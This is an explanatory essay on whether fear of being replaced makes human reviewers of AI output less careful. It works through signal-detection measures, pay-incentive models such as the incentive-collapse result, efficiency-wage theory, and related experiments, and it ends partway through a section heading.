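# Reviewer motivation and job insecurity in human oversight of AI

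## What AI reviewers do and how careful checking is measured

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and many companies rely on it even where no law requires it. Some reviewers expect the system they check to replace them. Do reviewers check less well when the system may take their jobs?

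Job insecurity could make people who review AI output either less careful or more careful. A reviewer with no future in the job has little to lose by skimming, and perhaps some reason to hope that the machine fails. The same person might instead read everything twice to show the employer what would be missed without a human. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Insecurity and Employee Performance* (Sverke, Låstad and colleagues, 2019) covers both possibilities for insecure work in general: stress theories predict that threatened workers withdraw, while another view holds that they try harder to look worth keeping. No published experiment appears to have settled the question for AI review by counting the errors people catch when the system they are checking threatens their jobs. The answer therefore has to come mostly from related evidence, which is easy to misuse unless we are clear about who reviewers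 are, what threatens them, and what "checking less well" means.

### Who reviews AI, and what they can do

A reviewer is a person who checks an AI system's outputs or decisions and can approve, correct or reject them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring, which means observing a system's behavior and comparing it with some standard, and intervening. Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, passing a decision to someone more senior, or retraining the system. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), organizations typically give the reviewer's role to subject-matter experts or people specially trained to spot AI failures. Reviewers' authority varies considerably by job.

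Raters have the least authority. AI companies and their contractors pay them to score or rewrite a model's answers, usually to train or test the model. A rater can mark an answer down or supply a better one, but has no say in whether the company releases the model. Annotators who check labels suggested by an AI are in much the same position. An error they accept can end up in the training data of the next system. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this kind of checking with 2,784 online workers. They looked at ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure attributed to an AI, and either accepted the figure or marked it wrong.

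Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, often after an automated classifier has flagged the posts. They can leave a post up, take it down or escalate it, under policies set by others.

Engineers who review AI-written code have more authority. They usually review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base, and can reject them outright. Many engineers describe themselves as strict gatekeepers. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 59.5 percent of respondents described conditions that they set before reviewing AI-authored changes, such as a human rationale, disclosure of AI use, or a clear human owner. Most of the 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests. However, in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated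 pull requests on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. The authority to reject a change has little value if nobody reads it. The survey and GitHub findings can both be true, since the surveys recorded what engineers say about their own judgment.

Professionals such as doctors, teachers, lawyers and managers also sign off on AI drafts. They can usually edit the drafts as they please, and they are responsible for the result. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, according to the medical reference service epocrates, and 75 percent of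 the physicians considered the drafts safe.

### Job insecurity and replacement threat

Job insecurity is a worker's perception that continued employment is under unwanted threat. Because it is a perception, workers whose jobs are safe can have it, and workers who are about to be dismissed may not. The threat must also be unwanted, so the definition excludes a worker who looks forward to a redundancy payment. Sverke and colleagues also report two distinctions that researchers commonly draw. The first is between quantitative insecurity, which concerns losing the job, and qualitative insecurity, which concerns losing valued parts of it. The second is between the cognitive side, believing that the job is at risk, and the affective side, feeling anxious about it. A worker may have the belief without much of the anxiety.

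Replacement threat is job insecurity caused by the system the worker reviews. It gives reviewers motives that ordinary job insecurity does not. If a moderator fears being replaced by a classifier, the moderator's own corrections may help to improve it, and the moderator may welcome its failures. A moderator who fears that the company will move the office to a cheaper country is also insecure, but nothing they do to the classifier's queue will change the company's plans.

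Most existing research measures a broader fear of being replaced by AI. *When AI threatens future careers* defines "AI job replacement threat" as the belief that AI may shrink one's career opportunities or make one's skills less valuable, and applies the term to university students who have no job to lose yet. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* treats the prospect of replacement as a threat to identity, in which employees feel insecure about their jobs because they expect to lose the tasks through which they express who they are at work. Neither definition requires the worker to be checking the AI system that poses the threat. Gallup's polling suggests that using AI frequently does not ease the fear of losing a job to it, and Gallup raises the possibility that frequent users start to feel expendable.

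### Other reasons why people check badly

People can check AI badly even when they aren't worried about their jobs. The most familiar reason is automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score and told them that either a human or an AI had given the score. According to PsyPost's account of the experiment, the teachers were significantly less likely to correct a score that was too harsh when they were told it came from an AI.

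In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system whose accuracy fell from 90 percent to 60, then 50, then zero. The participants' own accuracy fell from 81 to 58 percent. Half of them first gave a verdict without the AI's advice, and those verdicts did not get worse, so they could still hear the difference but often followed the AI's advice anyway. Only 12.5 percent mentioned the decline afterwards without prompting. The participants were laboratory volunteers whose jobs did not depend on the outcome, so a poor catch rate in a real workplace is not by itself evidence of replacement threat.

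Boredom and lost skill are older problems. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks while their skills for those tasks decay from disuse. Later work on vigilance confirmed that people get worse at monitoring a system over time when it rarely fails. Reviewers can also have too much to do. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth distinguishes the exhaustion of evaluating too much AI output from the drift that sets in when there is too little to do, and notes that the same person can suffer both on the same day.

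Workload, training and model quality tend to change at the same time as the threat of replacement. A company that plans to automate a department may well lengthen the review queue, cut the training budget and install a better model in the same quarter. If checking then gets worse, researchers cannot tell why from a before-and-after comparison. A proper test would vary the threat and hold the other factors fixed.

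### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

It would also need a good measure of checking. The two simplest measures are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, combines the two rates into measures of the reviewer's ability and caution. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who oversee AI.

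Suppose that every output gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. Correct outputs mostly arouse little and wrong ones mostly arouse more, but the two groups overlap, and the theory draws each as a bell curve of the same width. The reviewer flags whatever passes a certain point. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The threshold, c, is how far the reviewer's flagging point lies from the midpoint between the curves:

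c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 because half the area lies below the middle, while z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A larger d′ means the reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones more easily. A reviewer with a larger c needs more suspicion before flagging an output, and so flags less.

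In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong. A baseline reviewer catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 correct ones, so H = 0.80, F = 0.10 and d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 ≈ 2.12. The table compares this reviewer with three changed versions.

| Reviewer | H | F | Errors caught (of 50) | Correct outputs flagged (of 950) | d′ | c | Share of all 1,000 judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
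| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.10 | 40 | 95 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 89.5% |
| Lost sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.20 | 30 | 190 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 79.0% |
| Higher threshold | 0.60 | 0.03 | 30 | 29 | 2.12 | 0.81 | 95.1% |
| Flags more readily | 0.90 | 0.20 | 45 | 190 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 80.5% |

In the second and third rows, the hit rate has fallen by the same amount, with the reviewer missing 20 errors instead of the baseline 10. The reviewer with lost sensitivity has become worse at seeing errors and also raises twice as many false alarms as before. The reviewer with the higher threshold can still see errors as well as before but reports them only when nearly certain. An employer would want to respond differently to each reviewer, but couldn't tell them apart from the hit rate alone.

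Overall accuracy is misleading here. The reviewer with the higher threshold lets through twice as many errors as the baseline reviewer but still scores higher, 95.1 percent against 89.5, because most of the score comes from approving correct outputs, which are very common. Someone who approved all 1,000 outputs without reading any would score 95 percent.

A reviewer's threshold for flagging errors can shift a lot while the share of errors it catches barely changes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit another model's recommendations, which came with longer or shorter accounts of how that model had supposedly checked its work. The auditors caught at least 99 percent of the errors throughout, but the most susceptible auditor's false-alarm rate rose from 58 to 96 percent as the accounts grew more detailed. Because the auditors were machines,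 the result illustrates the measure but is not evidence about human motives.

A reviewer who catches every error has H = 1, and z(1) is infinite. Researchers avoid this problem by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of wrong outputs, a correction that appears in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026). With only four wrong outputs, as in the physicians' simulation, a perfect score then becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 0.90, so small tests give rough answers. Measuring reviewers this way also requires someone to know which outputs are wrong. In ordinary work nobody does, so these figures come from experiments or from planted errors, which are known mistakes that a researcher or employer slips into the queue.

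Real reviewers can fall well short of the baseline in the table. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44 percent of planted errors with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. These rates give a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, which means the experts had trouble seeing the errors and were also reluctant to object. They caught 55 percent of the largest errors and 29 percent of the smallest.

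In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, how readily participants marked the AI's figures as wrong varied with the effort required and with their attitude to AI. Participants who had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong marked fewer, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms, which is the pattern a higher threshold for flagging would produce. Participants who were skeptical of AI missed fewer errors, raised more false alarms and were more accurate overall. Their higher accuracy was partly due to the design, in which four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Where only one output in twenty is wrong, flagging more readily can lower accuracy, as the bottom row of the table shows.

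One experiment is relevant to replacement but does not test it directly. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gave managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. Some managers were told that the drafts came from an AI tool, others from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and the rest from a human called Alex. Across all 813 managers, the label made no significant difference. Among those whose firms already list AI agents on their organization charts, the AI employee label lowered the review score by about 16 percent compared with the AI tool label. The score combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are right, and both fell. This suggests lower sensitivity, because a higher threshold for flagging errors would, on its own, normally raise the share of flags that are right.

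Replacement threat may not explain this result, because the label did not change how much the managers worried about job security. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* does report that one manager told the team that putting AI on the chart is the way to make people feel easily replaced. The label did lead managers to assign less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and more to the AI. In any case, an effect in one subgroup is weak evidence when the result for the whole sample is null.

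### How motivation could change these numbers

Gaube and colleagues identify two points at which motivation can affect a reviewer's work. Poor motivation can keep a reviewer from noticing the signs of an error, and an unwilling reviewer may notice them but not act. The threat of being replaced could affect the reviewer at either point, in several ways.

The first is less effort. Suppose the baseline reviewer reads three-quarters of the queue as carefully as ever and approves the rest unread. H falls to 0.60 and F to 0.075, so d′ drops to about 1.69 and c rises to about 0.59. Both measures change even though the reviewer is as skilled as before, so a lower d′ reported alone could be mistaken for a loss of skill.

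A reviewer can be distracted without deciding to slack off. Someone who reads every output while thinking about rent or another job application takes in less of each output. This should lead to fewer hits and more false alarms, as in the second row of the table.

The effects of resentment are harder to predict. Hallsworth imagines a professional who has lost the interesting part of the work to an AI and starts flagging its answers out of boredom or ill will, without believing they are wrong. If the baseline reviewer did this to one in ten of the outputs they thought they should approve, they would catch one more error and raise about 86 more false alarms. A resentful reviewer could just as easily let errors through in the hope that the system fails publicly.

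Withholding corrections may not affect H or F. A rater can flag an answer as wrong, which counts as a hit, but withhold the explanation or better answer that would have helped train the model. The employer then gets poor training data even though the detection score is good.

Finally, a reviewer may overrule the AI to look useful. The bottom row of the table shows such a reviewer, who catches 45 errors to the baseline reviewer's 40 but also flags 190 correct outputs to the baseline reviewer's 95. An employer who counted only the caught errors would think this reviewer did better work.

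## Why rare AI errors make careful review costly to reward

Even a reviewer with a secure job can have little reason to read carefully, because reading always takes effort but changes the result only when the AI has made a mistake. If the AI errs once in a thousand outputs, the reviewer reads 999 correct outputs for each one that contains a mistake. An employer who pays for accurate results is therefore paying mostly for the AI's accuracy, and the reviewer receives that money whether or not they read anything.

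In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described the human-AI contracting paradox, in which it costs more to keep a person checking an AI as the AI becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li generalized this result, which they call incentive collapse, in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

### The price of a reviewer's attention

The AI produces a wrong output with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, where 0 means approving the output unread, and bears a cost c(e) in time and concentration. If the output is wrong, the reviewer catches and corrects it with probability q(e). The final output is therefore wrong only when the AI errs and the reviewer misses the error:

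accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q(e))

The reviewer knows p and the pay rule. The employer can find out whether outputs are correct but can't see effort. The model has no false alarms, so q(e) is the hit rate.

Now take the easy case in which q(e) = e and c(e) = ½e², and suppose the employer pays R for each correct output. The reviewer's expected pay, minus the cost of effort, is

R[1 − p(1 − e)] − ½e²

More effort raises expected pay at the rate Rp and the cost of effort at the rate e. The reviewer stops adding effort when the two rates are equal, at e = Rp. To keep effort at 0.5, the employer must therefore set R to 0.5/p. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison between rows matters.

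| AI error rate (p) | Pay per correct output needed for e = 0.5 | Effort if pay stays at 5 | AI errors per 1,000 outputs | Errors missed if pay stays at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.05 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.005 | 1 | about 1 |

The work is equally hard in every row, since an effort of 0.5 always costs the reviewer 0.125 per output. But at p = 0.01 and R = 50, a reviewer who approves everything unread earns 49.50 per output on average, while one who works at 0.5 earns 49.75. Only the extra 0.25, which is also the same in every row, rewards checking. The other 49.50 comes from outputs the AI got right.

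If pay stays at 5 while the AI's error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the reviewer goes from catching half the errors to catching one in twenty, but the last column shows that far fewer errors go uncaught. An employer who cares only about that total should take the more accurate AI. But the human check is then almost worthless, which is a problem if the law requires it or if the remaining errors are the most harmful ones.

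Even the gain in accuracy depends on the reviewer knowing how good the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited time among projects. When the workers judged the AI correctly, a better AI improved joint performance, because they spent less effort on each project and finished more of them. When they overrated it, joint performance could fall as the AI improved. The same can happen in the simple case above. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10 percent to 6 percent, but the reviewer believes it is 1 percent. With pay at 5, effort drops to 0.05, and the reviewer misses 57 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 50.

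### Can a cleverer pay scheme avoid the problem?

Yin and colleagues first considered linear schemes, such as a fixed reward for each correct output or for each correct output in a random spot check. They proved that if the reviewer is risk-neutral, caring only about average pay, expected pay must be at least C/p, where p is the AI's error rate and C is a constant that depends on how much effort the employer wants. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the minimum. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case.

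They then allowed any payment rule that depends only on which outputs turn out to be correct and never pays less when more of them are correct. Such rules include bonuses for reaching an accuracy target and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. A risk-neutral reviewer's expected pay must still be at least C log(1/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, but much more slowly than 1/p. Between p = 0.1 and p = 0.001, 1/p rises a hundredfold while log(1/p) triples.

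The proof also assumes that one pay rule must sustain effort at every possible error rate. An employer who knows p can pay much less. Suppose p is 0.01 and the employer pays about 82 for each batch of 100 outputs, but only if all 100 are correct. A risk-neutral reviewer would again choose an effort of 0.5, and the average cost would be about 0.50 per output instead of 49.75. But a reviewer who works as hard as the employer wants would still lose the whole bonus on about 39 percent of batches. The employer would also have to determine whether all 100 outputs were correct, which is the work it hired the reviewer to do.

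Another assumption is that pay can never be negative. At p = 0.01, fining the reviewer 50 for each wrong output would create as strong an incentive as a reward of 50, but the fines would average only 0.25 per output. A base payment of 0.375 would cover the fines and the effort. Few employers can fine their staff like this. They can dismiss them, but the threat of dismissal is weaker when the reviewer expects to lose the job anyway.

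Yin and colleagues propose planting errors to solve this problem, but they tested the idea only on simulated reviewers. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work lists three other responses that may be rational for a company: delaying adoption of the AI, dropping the human check and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

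The same summary recommends AI with predictable weak spots, which the simple model suggests could save a lot of money. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs, and all ten fall among 100 outputs that the reviewer can recognize as risky. The error rate within that group is 10 percent, so the employer can pay 5 per correct output there and nothing extra elsewhere. The total is about 475, compared with about 49,750 for the same effort across all 1,000.

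### An early test with recruiters

These results are about rational reviewers, and real ones may behave differently. In an early field experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to judge 44 résumés each for a software job that required mathematical ability. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The right answers were known because the résumés used data from an international survey that had tested people's math skills.

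Some recruiters worked without AI. Others each received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent, or 100 percent of the time, and they knew roughly how accurate theirs was. The first 12 résumés were for practice, so the analysis covers only the other 32. It also leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The table gives approximate results, adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics.

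| AI assistance | Seconds per résumé | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | n/a | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 30 | 53% | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 19 | 74% | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 19 | 85% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85 percent AI, which is clear evidence that the AI's quality affected effort. But recruiters with the 85 percent AI took about as long as those with no AI, so it looks more like the weaker AI raised effort than like the stronger one lowered it. The groups opened nearly the same number of résumé sections.

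The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the 75 and 85 percent groups could easily be due to chance (p-value = 0.52). On a ten-point score that also reflected the recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI did better by about 0.2 points, which is on the edge of statistical significance. Dell'Acqua found that much of the weaker AI's advantage came from the more experienced recruiters.

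*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) points out that recruiters using the 85 percent AI overruled it too often. They would have scored about ten points higher by "falling asleep" completely and accepting everything it recommended. Collins also notes that the two AIs were described differently. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", so either the wording or the accuracy figure could have changed how hard people worked. Results from AIs that are wrong 15 or 25 percent of the time are also a poor guide to what happens when errors are one in a thousand.

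### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, worked out when a rational person should accept an AI's advice, and then tried to change people's behavior with bonuses. In their model, the person accepts if

P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ/(γ + β)

Here λ is the cost of thinking the problem through, γ is the reward for a correct answer, and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the reward is 6 pence, there is no penalty, and thinking feels like losing 1 penny. Someone who would be right 80 percent of the time alone should then accept advice from an AI that is right only 64 percent of the time, and so would over-rely on the AI without trusting it too much.

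In their experiment, 180 online participants had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, they could accept the AI's label or solve it themselves. A control group earned 6 pence per correct label. A flat-bonus group earned 3 pence per correct label, plus 3 pence if they had solved the picture themselves. A targeted-bonus group earned 3 pence per correct label, plus 6 pence if they had solved the picture themselves and the AI's confidence was low. The maximum payout was the same for everyone.

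The bonuses made people accept the AI's label much less often. The control group accepted it 50.5 percent of the time, the targeted-bonus group 19.9 percent, and the flat-bonus group 13.0 percent. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 64.3 percent in the control group, 65.3 percent with the targeted bonus, and 63.2 percent with the flat one. The targeted bonus helped more on the ten pictures where people usually beat the AI, with accuracy of 57.3 percent compared with 49.9 percent in the control group.

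Holstein and colleagues report that all of these differences are statistically significant, but their test statistics look far too large for groups of 60 people. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, which would ordinarily give a t-value of about 0.5, but they report 5.04. The fall in reliance is large enough to be significant under a more conventional test, but the accuracy gains probably are not.

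Some participants also gamed the bonus by choosing to solve a picture and then submitting the AI's answer. The rate of such matching answers was 45 percent with the flat bonus and 17 percent in the control group. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, but participants described copying the AI's answer for the money. An employer who rewards independent judgment may therefore get reviewers who only appear to judge independently.

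### When workers check and when they pass work through

Many reviewers could also do the whole task themselves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, pass on an AI's result unread, or check the AI's result. Checking is worthwhile when the effort it takes is less than the AI's error rate multiplied by the chance of spotting an error and by what the worker gains from redoing the task. Because the error rate is again a multiplier, an AI that makes fewer errors gives the worker less reason to check.

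Their example values show how a sensible worker can approve bad work. The worker gains 8 from a success, loses 6 from a failure, and is right 75 percent of the time when working by hand. The AI is right only 65 percent of the time but requires no effort from the worker. If the effort of doing the task by hand is valued at 2.5, the worker's expected payoff is 2.0 from working by hand and 3.1 from passing on the AI's work unread. A worker who is bad at spotting the AI's errors will therefore pass it on. The employer, who gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, would rather have the manual work, which is worth 6.75 after a small allowance for the worker's effort, compared with 4.9 for the unchecked AI output.

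Workers who are good at spotting errors will give the task to the AI and check the result, and the employer can benefit. With these values, if the AI's error rate falls from 35 percent to 5 percent, a worker needs seven times as much skill at spotting errors before any checking is worthwhile.

The model also predicts that a small improvement in the AI can switch a worker from doing all the work by hand to delegating all of it. This is because the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. Huang and colleagues found that the switch becomes gradual if each further increase in delegation burdens the worker more than the last.

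Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on one clinician reading 38 cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases (44.7 percent) when working alone and in 15 (39.5 percent) with AI help. The AI alone matched them in 14 (36.8 percent). Time per case fell by about a third with the AI. From these figures, Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician detected about 9 percent of the AI's errors, but this estimate rests on a difference of one case between the assisted clinician and the AI. They present the example as a demonstration of how to fit the model, not as a test of it.

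### What if reviewers care, or employers can see effort?

The analysis so far treats money as the reviewer's main motive. Many reviewers also care about other things, but whether this solves the problem depends on what those things are. Suppose a reviewer values each correct final output at v, on top of the accuracy pay R. In the simple case, effort becomes (R + v)p, which still shrinks toward zero as the AI's error rate p falls. A doctor who would be horrified to send a patient bad advice may have a large enough v to stay careful. Without accuracy pay, however, v would have to be 500 to keep effort at 0.5 when p is 0.001.

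Dell'Acqua's theoretical model leads to the same conclusion without including pay. The recruiter wants only to be right, and can guarantee a correct decision by investigating, at an effort cost of C. If C is 0.1, the recruiter investigates only when the AI's signal puts the chance that the candidate is good between 10 and 90 percent. A more precise AI leaves fewer candidates in that range. The recruiter decides on the others without investigating, and some of those decisions are wrong.

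If a reviewer enjoys checking, so that each unit of effort brings satisfaction k, effort becomes Rp + k, and k does not shrink as the AI improves. This kind of motivation exists. Gans, in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, analyzes jobs in which workers enjoy some productive tasks and voluntarily give them unpaid time. Approving a long run of correct outputs may not be one of those tasks. Holstein and colleagues cite research in which working with AI often improved performance but could also reduce intrinsic motivation.

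An employer who can see effort can pay for it directly and doesn't need to pay for accuracy. In the simple case, an effort of 0.5 costs the reviewer 0.125, so paying slightly more than that for the effort would be enough at any error rate. Software can already log a reviewer's time, clicks and edits, and Huang and colleagues found that rewarding visible verification makes more workers in their model check the AI's output. But logged time is an imperfect measure of effort, because a reviewer can leave a page open for two minutes without reading it.

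Employers may also lack a correct answer to check raters' work against, because many ratings are matters of preference. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) examines contracts for raters whose care the company cannot observe directly. It considers two kinds of monitoring, checks by experts and checks of whether raters are consistent with themselves. Expert checks bring back much of the cost the company hoped to avoid. Consistency is cheaper to measure, but a rater who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent without reading either answer.

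## How expected replacement changes the reward for effort

An employer that can't afford to pay for accuracy can still fire reviewers it catches skimming. But dismissal is only a punishment if the reviewer would otherwise have kept the job. A reviewer who expects the AI to take over in three months has about three months' pay to lose, however good the job is.

*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) presents the standard model of this problem, which was developed to explain why unemployment persists. If fired workers could immediately find equally good jobs, the threat of firing would not stop them from shirking. Employers therefore pay more than the going rate, so that workers have something to lose. When all employers do this, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment means that fired workers lose wages while they look for another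 job. For reviewers, the relevant part of the model is one worker's choice between working and shirking.

### The no-shirking condition

The worker earns a wage w. Careful work takes effort, which costs the worker the equivalent of e a year in money. A worker who shirks avoids that cost, but the employer catches and fires shirkers at a rate of q a year. If q is 2, the employer catches a shirker after six months on average. Jobs also end at a rate of b a year whatever the worker does. The worker discounts the future at a rate r, and V is the value of being out of the job, including any benefits and the chance of finding other work.

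Let N be the value of the job to someone who works carefully, and S its value to someone who shirks. Each can be treated like an asset that pays a yearly return:

rN = w − e + b(V − N)

rS = w + (b + q)(V − S)

The careful worker gets the wage minus the cost of effort, and at rate b swaps the job for life without it. The shirker keeps the whole wage but loses the job at the faster rate b + q. Subtracting rV from both sides of each equation and rearranging gives what the job is worth over and above being out of it:

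N − V = (w − e − rV)/(r + b)

S − V = (w − rV)/(r + b + q)

The worker chooses to be careful if N is at least as large as S. Setting the first expression greater than or equal to the second, multiplying out and canceling leaves the no-shirking condition:

w ≥ rV + (r + b + q)e/q

A higher b, the rate at which workers leave their jobs for reasons other than shirking, raises the wage the employer has to pay to prevent shirking. Shapiro and Stiglitz explain that someone who will have to leave anyway "might as well cheat on the firm."

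The table shows the size of this effect with V held fixed, r = 0.05 and q = 2. The last column assumes that careful reading is as burdensome to the reviewer as losing $10,000 a year.

| Rate at which the job ends (b) | Expected time left | Required wage above rV | If e = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 1.075e | $10,750 |
| 1 | 1 year | 1.525e | $15,250 |
| 4 | 3 months | 3.025e | $30,250 |

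In each row, the first $10,000 only makes up for the effort. The rest makes the job worth protecting, and it rises 27-fold, from $750 to $20,250. It rises because the job must always be worth at least e/q, here $5,000, more than being out of it. A reviewer with ten years left can collect that advantage slowly, but one with three months left has to collect it in that time.

An employer could also keep the old wage and watch more closely. With b = 4 and a wage of 1.075e above rV, q would have to rise from 2 to 54, which means catching a shirker within about a week instead of six months. But a company winding a team down may well stop auditing it. If q falls to 1, the required wage rises to 5.05e above rV.

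These figures assume that the job could end at any time. A known closing date has a different effect, because the pay still to come shrinks steadily as the date approaches. With b at 0.1, a wage of 1.075e above rV is only just enough to keep a reviewer careful when no date is set, so the reviewer would stop working carefully as soon as the company announced any closing date. A wage of 3.025e above rV would keep the reviewer careful until about eleven weeks before the closing date.

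The employer may decide that careful work is no longer worth paying for. Fahn, Li and Sun reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*. In their model, AI makes satisfactory work much easier but very good work only somewhat easier, so it costs more to motivate people to aim for very good work. Firms may then replace well-paid, demanding jobs with badly paid, undemanding ones.

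The model exaggerates how suddenly people would change because it lets them choose only full effort or none. In it, a moderate rise in b has no effect on a reviewer whose wage is far above the threshold, but a reviewer whose wage is close to it stops making any effort. Shapiro and Stiglitz note that letting effort vary by degrees would not change the direction of their results.

### Who gets replaced first?

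So far, b has been the same for careful and careless reviewers. That assumption fits a company that has decided to automate a whole moderation queue by the summer. Other plans make the risk of replacement depend on how well people review. A company might keep its best reviewers to audit the AI and let the weakest go first. Or it might train the AI on its reviewers' corrections, so that good reviewing gets them replaced sooner.

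The same equations cover all of these cases if careful reviewers lose their jobs at a total rate of n a year and careless ones at a total rate of s:

w ≥ rV + (r + s)e/(s − n)

The table adds a replacement risk of 0.9 a year to the secure job above and varies only who faces it. The careless reviewer's rate always includes the 2-a-year risk of being caught.

| Threat | Careful reviewer's rate (n) | Careless reviewer's rate (s) | Required wage above rV | Predicted effect on effort |
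|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.075e | Baseline |
| Replacement regardless of performance | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.525e | Lower |
| Weakest performers replaced first | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.052e | Slightly higher |
| Good reviewing speeds up replacement | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.955e | Much lower |

Replacing the weakest reviewers first is the only plan of the three that makes careful work easier to motivate, because it adds to the punishment for shirking. But this benefit disappears if the remaining reviewers expect to be replaced soon afterwards. Suppose careful reviewers face a total rate of job loss of 1 a year and careless ones a rate of 6. The required wage above rV is then 1.21e, which is lower than 1.525e but higher than it would be with no threat of replacement.

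This kind of threat also works only if the employer knows who the weakest reviewers are. Overall accuracy can make a reviewer who lets errors through look better than one who catches them, as the earlier example of 1,000 outputs showed. If the employer ranks people by speed, careful readers may look like the weakest performers, and the threat then discourages careful reading.

If good reviewing speeds up replacement so much that careful reviewers would lose their jobs as fast as careless ones, then s − n is zero and no wage is high enough to motivate careful work. An expert whose corrections supply most of a model's training data might be in a similar position. A rater who is one of thousands probably isn't, because one person's answers hardly affect when the model is good enough to replace them. The prediction for that rater is the ordinary loss of effort in the second row. Whether people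 deliberately hold back what they know is a separate question.

### A laboratory test of the threat

Cabrales, Hernández and Sánchez, in *Robots, labor markets and universal basic income*, tested a threat aimed at the weakest performers. They paid 900 people, nearly all of them university students, to count letters and add up numbers. In the control group, everyone went on to a second paid round. In the other groups, a robot could take a participant's place in that round. Some of these groups used a fixed rule under which a participant who had done worse than a randomly assigned robot had a 90 percent chance of being replaced. In others, participants who played managers chose whom to replace.

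First-round output was statistically the same in the control group as in the groups under threat, although the study's theory predicted that threatened workers would work harder to avoid being replaced. Workers also did not work harder after their managers kept them on when a more productive robot was available.

This is evidence against a large motivating effect, at least in the laboratory, but we can infer little from it about careful reviewing. People were already paid for what they produced in the first round, so they may have had little room to work harder. They stood to lose only one more round of a simple task, in an experiment with median earnings of about 12 euros. The experiment also did not include workers who would be replaced whatever they did, the case in which the no-shirking condition predicts less effort.

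### When the threat falls on a colleague

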